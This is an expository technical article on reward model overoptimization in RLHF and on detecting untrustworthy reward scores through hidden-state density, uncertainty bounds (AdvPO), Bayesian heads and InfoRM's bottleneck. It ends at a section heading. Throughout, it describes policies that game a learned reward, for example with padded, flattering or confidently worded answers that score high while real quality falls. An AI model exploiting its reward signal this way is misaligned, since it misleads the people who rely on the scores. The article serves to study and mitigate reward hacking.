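# Using hidden-state density estimates to flag untrustworthy reward model scores during optimization

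## How reward scores stop being reliable, and what a density estimate of hidden states is

A reward model is a neural network that gives a language model's answer a numerical score, which estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several drafts and to train chat assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But if developers optimize a language model too hard for higher scores, its answers start to get worse while the scores keep rising.

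One proposed remedy uses the reward model's hidden state, the long vector of internal values that the network computes for each answer just before it outputs the score. Researchers first record these vectors for a large set of familiar answers. They accept a new answer's score if its vector falls where the familiar ones are dense. If the vector falls in a nearly empty region, they treat the score as doubtful and lower it.

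### From pairs of answers to a single number

Building a reward model starts with an ordinary language model. Such a model ends in an unembedding layer, which turns the last hidden state into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, the developers took that layer off and put a projection to a single number in its place, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The recipe has barely changed. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, gives the default design: the network reads prompt and answer together, and a small linear head maps the hidden state at the final token to the score. With x for the prompt, y for the answer and h(x, y) for that hidden state, the score is

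r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

where w holds the weights of the head. The entries of h are the features. Because the head reads only the component of h that lies along w, two answers can have the same score and very different features, so the features contain information about an answer that the score leaves out.

The training data consist of pairs. An annotator sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability that the annotator picks answer a over answer b:

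P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training then adjusts the weights of the head and of the network beneath it to minimize the loss

−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

averaged over all pairs, where a is now the answer that the annotator chose. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the predicted probability of that choice is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the probability is 0.12 and the loss 2.13. Only the difference enters, as Lambert points out, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing and a score of 3.2 means little by itself. The loss also constrains the scores only through the answers that appear in the pairs. Nothing in it fixes the number for an answer of a quite different kind; there the network extrapolates.

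### Optimizing the score

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on human-written demonstrations to get the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Next, they train a reward model on preference pairs. Finally, they optimize a policy, which is a language model that starts as the SFT model and is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

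The standard algorithm for the last stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, in steps small enough to keep each new policy near the previous one. Most implementations also subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the policy's answer probabilities diverge from the SFT model's.

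Best-of-N is simpler and does not change the policy's weights. It samples N answers to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimization, which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures. To compute it, take the log of the ratio of each answer's probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the original policy, then average over the optimized policy's answers. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10 at N = 60,000.

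Both methods raise the proxy reward, the score of the learned reward model. Developers want to raise the gold reward, the quality that the proxy should track. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of how the two diverge. Because measuring gold reward with people is expensive, the team replaced human annotators with a gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters. For each pair of answers, the one it scored higher counted as preferred. The team collected 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimized policies against the proxies alone and afterwards scored the results with the gold model. This design gives the reward error, the gap between proxy and gold, for any answer at almost no cost.

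Gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial policy's gold reward set to zero, the fitted curves were

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance, so a policy at four times the KL of the peak is no better than the one it started from. On the reinforcement learning curve the same loss takes about 7.4 times the peak KL. The team had settled on the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and so lost gold reward more slowly. Proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly learned anything.

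Overoptimization is the stretch of optimization where proxy reward still rises but gold reward declines; "reward hacking" is the looser and more common term. It can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure. Overoptimization can also be measured without a synthetic gold model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used best-of-N on grade-school mathematics problems, where each answer is either right or wrong. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% at N = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

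Later work has kept the gold-model design but changed the model sizes. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, paired a 13-billion-parameter gold model with a 7-billion-parameter proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to study how much additional preference data helps. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold reward under best-of-N closely follows √log M, which grows by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. Because collecting more comparisons raises the peak so slowly, it would be useful to know which individual scores to distrust.

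Synthetic results from any study that uses this design might not carry over to human judges, because the gold model is itself a reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models correlate substantially with one another. The design also does not account for annotators' own errors.

### Why the gold reward falls

The case for looking at density depends on one interpretation of the curve. Suppose the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score would then partly select for noise that raises the score. If the gold reward and the noise had equal variances, half of every apparent gain would be real, so gold reward would keep rising with the proxy indefinitely. Gao and colleagues use this argument to show that such noise can explain why gold reward falls short of the proxy, but not why it declines.

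The team expected the decline to come mainly from what the literature on Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure) calls the extremal case. Optimization moves the policy's answers away from those the reward model was trained on, and the link between proxy and gold scores is weaker for these unfamiliar answers. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy extrapolates the pattern and gives high scores to answers far beyond the length at which extra text helps. They did not test this explanation by measuring how unfamiliar the answers were, and their argument leaves open that noise with a less convenient distribution causes some of the decline.

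### Measuring density in feature space

If reward scores become unreliable on unfamiliar answers, a detector needs a reference distribution, which is a set of answers whose features define what counts as near or far. Miao and colleagues use answers from the SFT model, so their detector measures whether the policy has moved from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues use the answers in the preference data, which measures whether the reward model was trained on anything similar.

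Density estimation means fitting a probability distribution to the reference features and then computing how probable the neighborhood of a new point is. The simplest useful choice is a single Gaussian, which needs only the mean μ of the reference features and their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a feature vector h is then

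D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The inverse covariance divides distance in each direction by how much the reference data vary along it. Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean zero and variances 25 and 1. The points (5, 0) and (0, 5) are both at Euclidean distance 5 from the mean, but their scaled distances are √(25/25) = 1 and √(25/1) = 5. If the reference data are Gaussian, the log density is −½D² plus a constant, where D is the scaled distance, so the density at (0, 5) is about 160,000 times lower than at (5, 0). About 61% of reference points have a scaled distance above 1, and fewer than four in a million have one above 5.

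Real feature vectors have thousands of entries, which makes the raw distance misleading. The average squared distance of the reference points from their mean equals the number of dimensions, so with 4,096 features an ordinary answer is about 64 from the mean. A distance is therefore informative only when compared with the distances of other familiar answers.

The method comes from image recognition. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) fitted one Gaussian per image class to the features of a trained classifier. They flagged images far from every class as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the reference data. In one test, they showed photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained to recognize objects and animals. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the classifier's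 confidence flagged 32% of the house numbers. The plain Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the nearest class using the last layer's features, flagged 55%. Adding a small adjustment to each image and combining distances from several layers raised this to 96%. Reward model detectors usually use only the last layer, as the 55% version did.

A reward model also has no classes, so one Gaussian has to cover everything from poems to program code. If the reference answers form separate clusters, an answer in the empty space between two of them can lie close to the overall mean and be scored as familiar. Other scores avoid the Gaussian or use something other than a density. Here, "feature distance" means any measure of how far an answer's features lie from the reference distribution.

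### Using the distance, and grading it

Once each answer has an uncertainty estimate U(x, y), the usual way to act on it is pessimism, which lowers a score in proportion to its uncertainty before optimizing it:

r(x, y) − λU(x, y)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues use this form for best-of-N, and it also works as a reward for PPO. U can be a feature distance or the spread of scores across several separately trained reward models. If λU were an upper bound on the reward error, the penalized score would be a lower bound on the gold reward. A distance doesn't guarantee this, so λ has to be tuned, and its value can change which answer wins. For example, if answer A scores 3.0 with an uncertainty of 2.0 and answer B scores 2.4 with an uncertainty of 0.2, B wins by 2.3 to 2.0 at λ = 0.5, but A wins by 2.5 to 2.35 at λ = 0.25. If the uncertainty is equally high for every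 candidate, the penalty doesn't affect the choice.

Researchers also test a detector before using it, most commonly by measuring its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines this as the probability that a randomly drawn OOD item gets a higher detection score than a randomly drawn familiar one, with half credit for ties. For example, suppose the detection score is distance, and three familiar answers lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 while two unfamiliar ones lie at 2.5 and 4. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

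A more practical measure is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, which is the share of familiar items wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that a detector with no information scores about 95%. Some papers instead set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar items and report the share of unfamiliar items accepted, so readers need to check the definition before comparing figures across papers. AUROC and the false-positive rate can give quite different impressions of the same detector. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tried to detect answers in a foreign language from a reward model's output scores. The AUROC was a respectable-sounding 73%, but the false-positive rate at the 95% setting was 71%.

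### Unfamiliar answers and wrongly scored answers

An AUROC depends on which items are labeled positive. Most detection benchmarks label unfamiliar items as positive, but someone optimizing a policy cares about wrongly scored items. A reward model can score both familiar and unfamiliar items correctly or incorrectly.

In the normal case, the input is familiar and the reward model scores it correctly. The reward model that LeVine and colleagues tested was trained on English summaries of English posts, and it agreed with the human labels on 72.3% of pairs from the same kind of data.

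A reward model can also misscore answers that resemble its training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers and scored them with five reward models, including the top model in a public ranking. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. The team did not measure feature density, but hedging is everyday language, so there is little reason to expect hedged answers to lie far from the training data. Some of these errors probably come from the preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests similar origins for the high scores given to jargon, flattery and vagueness. A density estimate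 will not flag an error that the reward model learned from its data, because the error occurs where the data are dense.

A reward model can score unfamiliar answers correctly. When LeVine and colleagues translated the summaries into French, Spanish and German, accuracy dropped to 65.7%, so the model still ranked about two pairs in three correctly. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) reports that reward models generalized well across even extreme shifts in the data, partly because they tend to give higher scores to text to which a language model assigns high probability. A penalty on distance lowers the scores of good answers that are unfamiliar but correctly scored.

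In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. These answers are both unfamiliar and wrongly scored, which is the only combination in which the penalty works as its designers intend.

The translation figures show that a detector can identify unfamiliar pairs perfectly and still be poor at identifying the reward model's mistakes. Suppose half the pairs are in English and half are translated, and a detector separates them perfectly. Its AUROC for unfamiliarity is 1. Given accuracies of 72.3% on English pairs and 65.7% on translated ones, its AUROC for pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly is only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Translation is a mild test, though, because nobody chose the translated answers for their high scores. An optimizer selects for high scores, so the unfamiliar answers it finds are more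 likely to be overrated than unfamiliar answers in general.

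## The view that distance in an ordinary reward model's last layer measures reward error

A reward model can score an unfamiliar answer correctly, so penalizing distance requires a reason to expect reward error to rise with it. Zhang, Ton and colleagues give the most developed argument for this in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), the conference version of their paper on adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO). They derive an upper bound on the reward error that depends on how well the preference data cover the direction of an answer's features. Computing the bound takes one ordinary reward model, the features of its training answers and a single matrix.

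### General features and a narrow head

A reward model's features come from a language model pretrained on enormous amounts of text, while the weights of its head come only from the preference data. Zhang and colleagues hold that such features are general enough to describe answers unlike any in the preference data. If so, the features should still be informative on an unfamiliar answer, and most of the error should come from weights that the preference data left uncertain.

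The team cites two lines of earlier work in support. In one, researchers retrained only a network's last layer, called its head, on a small dataset that lacked some misleading correlation, and the network became much more robust to that correlation. In the other, on weak-to-strong generalization, researchers fine-tuned a strong language model on a weaker model's noisy labels, and it still classified well once they fitted its head to correct labels. Both results show that a network's features can support a good head even when the existing head is bad, but they don't identify which answers the existing head gets wrong. To find those answers, the team borrowed a method from the theory of bandits, which studies how to choose among options while still learning how much reward each one gives.

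### From an error in the weights to an error in the score

Let ŵ be the head weights that training produced, and suppose for now that some other weights w* would give the gold reward exactly. The reward error on an answer with features h is then the size of (w* − ŵ) · h. To bound it, Zhang and colleagues build a matrix from all N answers in the preference data, chosen and rejected alike:

M = λ₀I + h₁h₁ᵀ + h₂h₂ᵀ + … + h_N h_Nᵀ

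Here I is the identity matrix, and λ₀ is a small constant that keeps M invertible (it has nothing to do with the penalty strength λ). M is large along directions in which many training answers have large features. The team then argues that, with probability 1 − δ, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the trained ones:

(w* − ŵ)ᵀ M (w* − ŵ) ≤ b²

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions with plenty of data and wide elsewhere. Its size b depends on the dataset and increases with the level of certainty required.

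The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a statement about scores. The inequality limits the dot product of two vectors to the product of their lengths. Multiplying one vector by M^½ and the other by M^−½ leaves their dot product unchanged, so

|(w* − ŵ) · h| ≤ √((w* − ŵ)ᵀ M (w* − ŵ)) · √(hᵀM⁻¹h) ≤ b√(hᵀM⁻¹h)

The last expression is AdvPO's uncertainty estimate, U(x, y) = b√(hᵀM⁻¹h). Since b is the same for every answer, only the square root varies.

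Suppose λ₀ is 1 and the preference data contain 99 feature vectors of length 1, all pointing in the same direction. Along that direction M equals 1 + 99 = 100, so the root for a new unit-length vector is √(1/100) = 0.1. In a direction with no training data, M equals 1 and the root is 1, so the possible error is ten times as large. Like a standard error, the root shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples.

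The same arithmetic applies to a misleading correlation. Suppose one feature stands for length and another for helpfulness, and all 99 training vectors point along the diagonal, where both rise together. A padded answer, long but unhelpful, has features (1, 0). Half of its squared norm lies along the diagonal and half lies across it, in a direction absent from the training data, so the root is √(0.5/100 + 0.5/1), or about 0.71. The estimate flags the kind of answer that Gao and colleagues had in mind when they described a proxy extrapolating from length. This works only because length and helpfulness are separate features in the example. If the annotators had seen padded answers and preferred them, the training data would cover that direction too, and the root would be small even though the weight was wrong.

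The root resembles a Mahalanobis distance, but M is not centered on the mean of the training features. If a single feature averages 10 in the training data with a standard deviation of 1, values of 0 and 20 both have a Mahalanobis distance of 10. Ignoring λ₀, the root at 20 is only twice its value for a typical answer at 10, and at 0 it is zero, because an error in the weight can't affect the score of an answer whose feature is zero. So U measures how strongly an answer's features would magnify an error in the head, not how rare the answer is. The two measures rank answers in nearly the same order if the training features average close to zero. M is also a sum, whereas a covariance matrix is an average, so U shrinks as the dataset grows while a Mahalanobis distance settles at a fixed value.

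U takes little computation. Developers invert M once, and each new answer then takes on the order of d² operations for d features. With 4,096 features, that is about 17 million multiplications, which is negligible compared with running a reward model with billions of parameters.

### How well the assumptions fit

The derivation needs the gold reward to be close to linear in the features, so Zhang and colleagues assume an infinitely wide network with a positive definite neural tangent kernel. For each pair of inputs, the kernel gives how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In the infinite-width limit, individual weights hardly move during training and the kernel stays fixed, so the network behaves like a linear model. A positive definite kernel means that the network can fit any labels on its training inputs. Under these conditions, the gold reward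 equals w* · h plus a remainder from the lower layers. Zhang and colleagues bound this remainder by a constant, which they then drop because it is the same for every answer.

The remainder can vary from answer to answer, even though its bound is constant. If the features misrepresented an unusual answer, the resulting error would be in the remainder, and U would not measure any of it.

Real reward models also depart from the assumptions. In the AdvPO experiments, the team fine-tuned all the weights of 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on the preference pairs for up to three epochs. The preference data therefore shaped the features as well as the head, which blurs the distinction between the two that the argument starts from. Zhang and colleagues reply that an earlier kernel-based study of language model fine-tuning made similar assumptions and worked well. That makes the approximation plausible,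 but they did not measure how much their own features changed during training.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each prompt and computed how much the head's weights would have to change to move each answer's score across the group's average. They then perturbed all the weights of a 1-billion-parameter reward model, all of which had been trained, and recorded how often each answer stayed on its side of the average. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.72. The reward model and the gold model also agreed more often about which side an answer belonged on when the answer was robust by the head-only measure. That measure is thus a fair guide to the fragility of the whole network, at least in this small model. But it divides the gap between an answer's score and the average by a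 feature distance, and an answer with a large gap stays on its side under most perturbations of any kind, so some of the correlation could come from the gap alone.

The most serious gap in the derivation is that M includes each answer separately, although comparisons contain information only about differences in reward. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) builds this limit on comparisons into its own method for optimizing policies on preference data. Suppose both answers in each of 50 pairs have the value 1 along some direction, perhaps because all of them are fluent English. M then includes 100 terms along that direction, and the root for a new unit-length vector there is about 0.1, as if the weight were well known. But that weight cancels out of every comparison, so the data don't keep its error inside the ellipsoid. This does little harm while the policy's answers are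 all fluent too, but if optimization pushes them along that direction, U will understate the possible error.

### Bayesian heads and the Laplace approximation

A Bayesian treatment of the head avoids this problem. It begins with a Gaussian prior over the head's weights and asks which weights remain plausible after the comparisons. The exact answer has no simple form, so researchers use the Laplace approximation: a Gaussian centered on the trained weights, whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the training loss at that point. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives the curvature as

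H = λ₀I + Σ p(1 − p)(h⁺ − h⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻)ᵀ

where the sum runs over pairs, h⁺ and h⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected answers, and p is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. The standard deviation of a new answer's score is √(hᵀH⁻¹h), which has the same form as AdvPO's root with H in place of M. In the example of the 50 fluent pairs, the differences along the shared direction are all zero, so the standard deviation there stays at 1. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model rates a pair as a toss-up and about 0.11 when p is 0.88, so pairs that the model already ranks confidently constrain the weights less. The *RewardUQ* team left this factor out to save computation.

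They froze the lower layers and fitted only the Bayesian head, which is closer to AdvPO's premise than AdvPO's own reward models are. They graded each method by a score that rewards confident correct comparisons and penalizes confident wrong ones. The Bayesian head came first in most settings, but an ensemble of small heads beat it when the training data came from the UltraFeedback dataset. Both methods' results depended heavily on the starting network. They did well with the Skywork reward models, which their developers had already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. They fell behind methods that also adapt the lower layers when the starting network was a general-purpose Qwen 3 model.

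This result counts against the first half of the AdvPO argument, because a well-chosen head was not enough when the features came from pretraining alone. It is more favorable to the second half, because treating the remaining uncertainty as uncertainty in the head worked well once developers had adapted the features to judging answers. However, the test used fixed sets of comparisons, and no policy was optimizing against the scores.

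*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the Laplace approximation to a finished reward model's head, which has about 512 weights, and uses the uncertainty to decide which comparisons to request from people. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies it to LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices inserted into a network's layers, so the uncertainty estimate can include some of the error in the features. The paper reports that using this estimate reduced overoptimization under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

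### Tracking the reward error during PPO

Zhang and colleagues tested whether U rises with the reward error as a policy overoptimizes. They used Anthropic HH, which has about 170,000 dialogues between people and an assistant, and TL;DR, which pairs Reddit posts with summaries. A 13-billion-parameter gold model relabeled half of each dataset, and the team trained 7-billion-parameter proxies on the new labels. They deliberately mislabeled 30% of the pairs, so the labels did not follow the Bradley–Terry model that the theorem requires. The proxies were 69% accurate on held-out pairs from Anthropic HH and 76% accurate on those from TL;DR.

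The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the proxy for 1,500 PPO steps, with the KL penalty set to zero to make overoptimization as severe as possible. Every 10 steps they logged the policy's answers and computed the proxy reward, the gold reward and U. For comparison, they also computed disagreement within two ensembles. One had three 7-billion-parameter reward models, which need far more memory and computation than the single proxy. The other had three 3-billion-parameter models, whose combined size is close to the proxy's.

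In the plots, U generally climbs as the proxy and gold rewards separate. The team also calculated the Pearson correlation between each uncertainty estimate and the gap between the two rewards:

| Uncertainty estimate | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| U from one 7B reward model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Disagreement of three 7B models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Disagreement of three 3B models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

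Adding two more small models to the ensemble did not fix its failure on TL;DR. When the team repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and policy, U still rose with the gap.

They also tried a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method whose uncertainty depends on an answer's distance from individual training answers. They used 2,000 training answers chosen at random. Unlike M, this method can detect empty space between clusters. It did about as well as U on Anthropic HH. On TL;DR, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold rewards still agreed, so the team preferred U.

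Correlations this close to 1 are weaker evidence than they look, because they mostly describe averages over the course of training. The reward gap widens steadily as PPO continues, so any other quantity that rises steadily, including the step count, will correlate with it. Suppose the average gap grows from 0 to 4 during training and average uncertainty grows from 1 to 2, but the two are unrelated among the answers sampled at any one step. The correlation across steps would be close to 1, yet the estimate would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same prompt. The small ensemble's negative correlation on TL;DR does show that an uncertainty estimate can fail this test. U passed, so it might help developers decide when to stop a training run, but using U to penalize individual answers requires evidence that it tracks reward error at that level.

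### Optimizing against the worst plausible head

AdvPO does not simply subtract U from each score. It trains the policy to do well under the least favorable head weights in the ellipsoid:

max over policies, min over w in the ellipsoid: E[w · h(policy answers)] − E[w · h(reference answers)] − β · KL

E is an average over prompts and answers, and β sets the strength of the usual KL penalty. The reference answers can be any acceptable answers, such as those annotators preferred or samples from the SFT model.

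The inner minimization has an exact solution. Let g be the average features of the policy's answers minus the average features of the reference answers. The worst weights in the ellipsoid are the trained weights shifted against g:

w = ŵ − (b / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)) M⁻¹g

Substituting them back leaves an ordinary maximization, of

ŵ · g − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β · KL

The first term is the policy's average lead over the reference answers in proxy reward. The second is the earlier uncertainty formula applied to the average difference g. This amounts to lowering each answer's score by (b / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)) · hᵀM⁻¹g. The reduction is largest for answers whose features point in the direction the policy has drifted, particularly where the preference data are sparse, and it becomes an increase for answers that point the opposite way.

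Penalizing the average feature difference is less pessimistic than penalizing every answer separately, because the length of an average vector is never more than the average of the lengths. Suppose that M is the identity, b is 1, and the policy gives two answers equally often, whose features differ from the reference by (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Separate penalties would be √10 each, or about 3.2. The average difference is (0, 1), so AdvPO's penalty is 1. Both answers are scored by the same head. If its weight on the first feature is too high, it overrates the first answer and underrates the second by the same amount, so it cannot overrate both as much as the separate penalties assume. Zhang and colleagues prove the general inequality and argue that too much pessimism keeps a policy from finding good answers. In their evaluation, GPT-4 and human annotators preferred AdvPO's answers to plain PPO's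 more often than the reverse. However, AdvPO does not penalize errors in opposite directions until the policy begins to favor one of them.

The reference answers matter because M is not centered. Without them, g would be the average feature vector itself, and the penalty would pull the policy toward a feature vector of zero, which has no particular connection to good answers, instead of toward the reference answers. Zhang and colleagues say that including them prevents excessive pessimism as long as their average gold reward is positive. That condition is hard to interpret when comparisons leave the zero point of the reward scale undefined. Rashidinejad and Tian give a clearer reason for subtracting a baseline in their own max-min objective, which is that preference data determine only differences in reward. The subtraction also removes from g anything that the policy's answers and the reference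 answers have in common, which partly fixes the problem with the fluent pairs.

In practice the team chose b by tuning rather than from the theorem, because they could not determine a suitable δ in advance. They tried values of 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b² and kept the one that stabilized the uncertainty late in training and gave the highest reward on held-out prompts. The ellipsoid therefore has no known probability of containing the true weights, and b works like any other penalty strength.

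Ono and colleagues object to using one worst-case head for all answers, because the correction then follows a single shared direction whether or not a particular answer's ranking is secure. AdvPO's reduction varies with an answer's features but ignores how far the answer leads its competitors. Ono and colleagues instead give each answer its own worst-case head. Let A be the answer's score minus the average score of the answers sampled for the same prompt, and let D be the Euclidean distance between its features and the group's average features. They multiply A by 1 − εD/|A|, where ε sets how wrong the head might be. With ε = 0.1 and D = 10, an answer that scores 2 above the average keeps half of its effect on the policy. An answer that scores 0.5 above the average gets a factor of −1, so the update makes it less probable instead of more.

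This version needs no preference data, which is an advantage when the reward model comes from another developer. But D now measures distance from the policy's other current answers instead of from a reference distribution. If all the answers to a prompt share a flaw, the flaw cancels out of D and the method cannot detect it.

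## The view that the feature space must first be reshaped

AdvPO uses the features of an ordinary reward model unchanged. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *InfoRM* that those features mix what people care about with much that they don't, so a large distance may say little about whether a score is trustworthy. They instead train a reward model that compresses each answer into a short vector before scoring it, and look for outliers among those vectors. In October 2025, Miao and colleagues extended the work with a statistical test for outliers and a penalty on distance.

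### Compressing the features

InfoRM keeps the language model at the base of the reward model and changes what comes after it. A linear layer turns the last hidden state, with its thousands of entries, into 128 means and 128 spreads (some versions use 256 of each). The model draws one random number from each of the 128 normal distributions that these define, and a small neural network computes the score from the draws. With m_j and t_j for the j-th mean and spread, and ε_j for standard normal noise, the compressed features are

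s_j = m_j + t_j ε_j

Because of the noise, the scoring network can use a compressed feature to distinguish answers only if the feature's mean differs between answers by much more than its spread.

For each preference pair, training minimizes

−log σ(g(s⁺) − g(s⁻)) + β(K⁺ + K⁻)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the compressed features of the chosen and rejected answers and g is the scoring network. The first term is the usual preference loss. K⁺ and K⁻ are KL divergences, one per answer, between the answer's normal distributions and standard normal ones with mean 0 and spread 1:

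K = ½ Σ (m_j² + t_j² − 1 − log t_j²)

A feature with mean 0 and spread 1 for every answer incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise. A feature with a spread of 0.5 whose mean is 1 for chosen answers and −1 for rejected ones incurs a penalty of 0.82 per answer, or 1.64 per pair, which adds 0.16 to the loss at β = 0.1. Including this feature lowers the total loss if it removes about a quarter or more of the 0.69 preference loss that random guessing gives.

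The weight β therefore sets the penalty for retaining information. If it is close to zero, the model can retain almost anything that fits in 128 numbers, but if it is too large, the model discards information it needs to rank answers. In the team's tests on Llama2-7B, policies did best at β = 0.1.

The design comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for learning representations that are informative about a target and otherwise as brief as possible. Its ideal objective here is to maximize

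I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. X is the text of the two answers, S their compressed features and Y the annotator's choice. The first term measures what the features reveal about the choice, and the second what they reveal about the text beyond that. Nobody can compute these quantities directly for long texts, so the team puts the preference loss in place of the first and K in place of the second.

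That second substitution changes what the model is penalized for. K is an upper bound on all the information the features contain about the text, including the part that bears on the choice, so useful information survives only if it lowers the preference loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Misleading information can survive in the same way. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, and the loss does not distinguish a good reason for a choice from a coincidence. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* gives length as an example of a bias that is hard to avoid, because the detailed answers people prefer also contain more words. It proposes its own information-based method for removing such biases.

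The bottleneck reduced length bias in practice. Across a dozen datasets in the 2024 paper, policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained against a standard reward model. Perhaps, once the model has better evidence of quality, length improves its predictions too little to justify the bottleneck's penalty for retaining it. If so, the bottleneck would work better against weak spurious correlations in the preference data than against strong ones.

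The compression barely reduces accuracy. On held-out pairs from Anthropic HH, which supplied the training data, InfoRM and a standard reward model differed by less than half a percentage point in seven of eight comparisons, and InfoRM led by 2.4 points in the eighth. On four benchmarks with other kinds of data, InfoRM was ahead by 0.4 to 6.2 points for all four base models that Miao and colleagues tried. Predicting the annotators' choices evidently doesn't require most of what an ordinary hidden state contains.

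The 2024 paper also tested InfoRM with a synthetic gold model built on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. Miao and colleagues used this gold model to label answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter model, flipped a quarter of the labels in one version of the data, and trained proxies of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When a policy optimized the standard proxy, gold reward eventually fell while proxy reward rose, most clearly with the flipped labels. With InfoRM as the proxy, both rewards kept rising. This is good evidence that the bottleneck produces a more robust reward model, but not that distance in the compressed space reveals the remaining errors.

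### Why hacked answers should become outliers

The team argues that a feature space containing only what matters to people has little harmless variation. An SFT model's answers about cooking and tax law may be far apart in an ordinary feature space. In a compressed space, they should be close together if they are equally good, while an answer that exploits the reward model should be far from both. The team also cites research in other fields where bottleneck features helped detect unfamiliar inputs.

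Using fewer dimensions should also help somewhat, because ordinary answers' distances then vary less. Suppose that an exploit shifts an answer by 5 standard deviations along one direction, which adds about 25 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. If the reference features are Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, the squared distances of ordinary answers average 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. The increase is then only about 0.3 standard deviations, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. With 128 dimensions, the average is 128 and the standard deviation is 16, so the same shift adds about one and a half standard deviations.

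The compression also has to preserve the shift, and it does preserve any shift that affects the score, because InfoRM's scoring network receives only the compressed features. An answer can therefore gain reward only by moving in the compressed space, whether it exploits the reward model or is actually better. Distance can single out hacking only if real improvements stay within the range that the SFT model's answers already cover and exploits leave it. This is plausible if the SFT model sometimes writes excellent answers and the policy learns to write them more often, but less plausible if the policy learns to do something the SFT model never did.

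### From distances to a share of flagged answers

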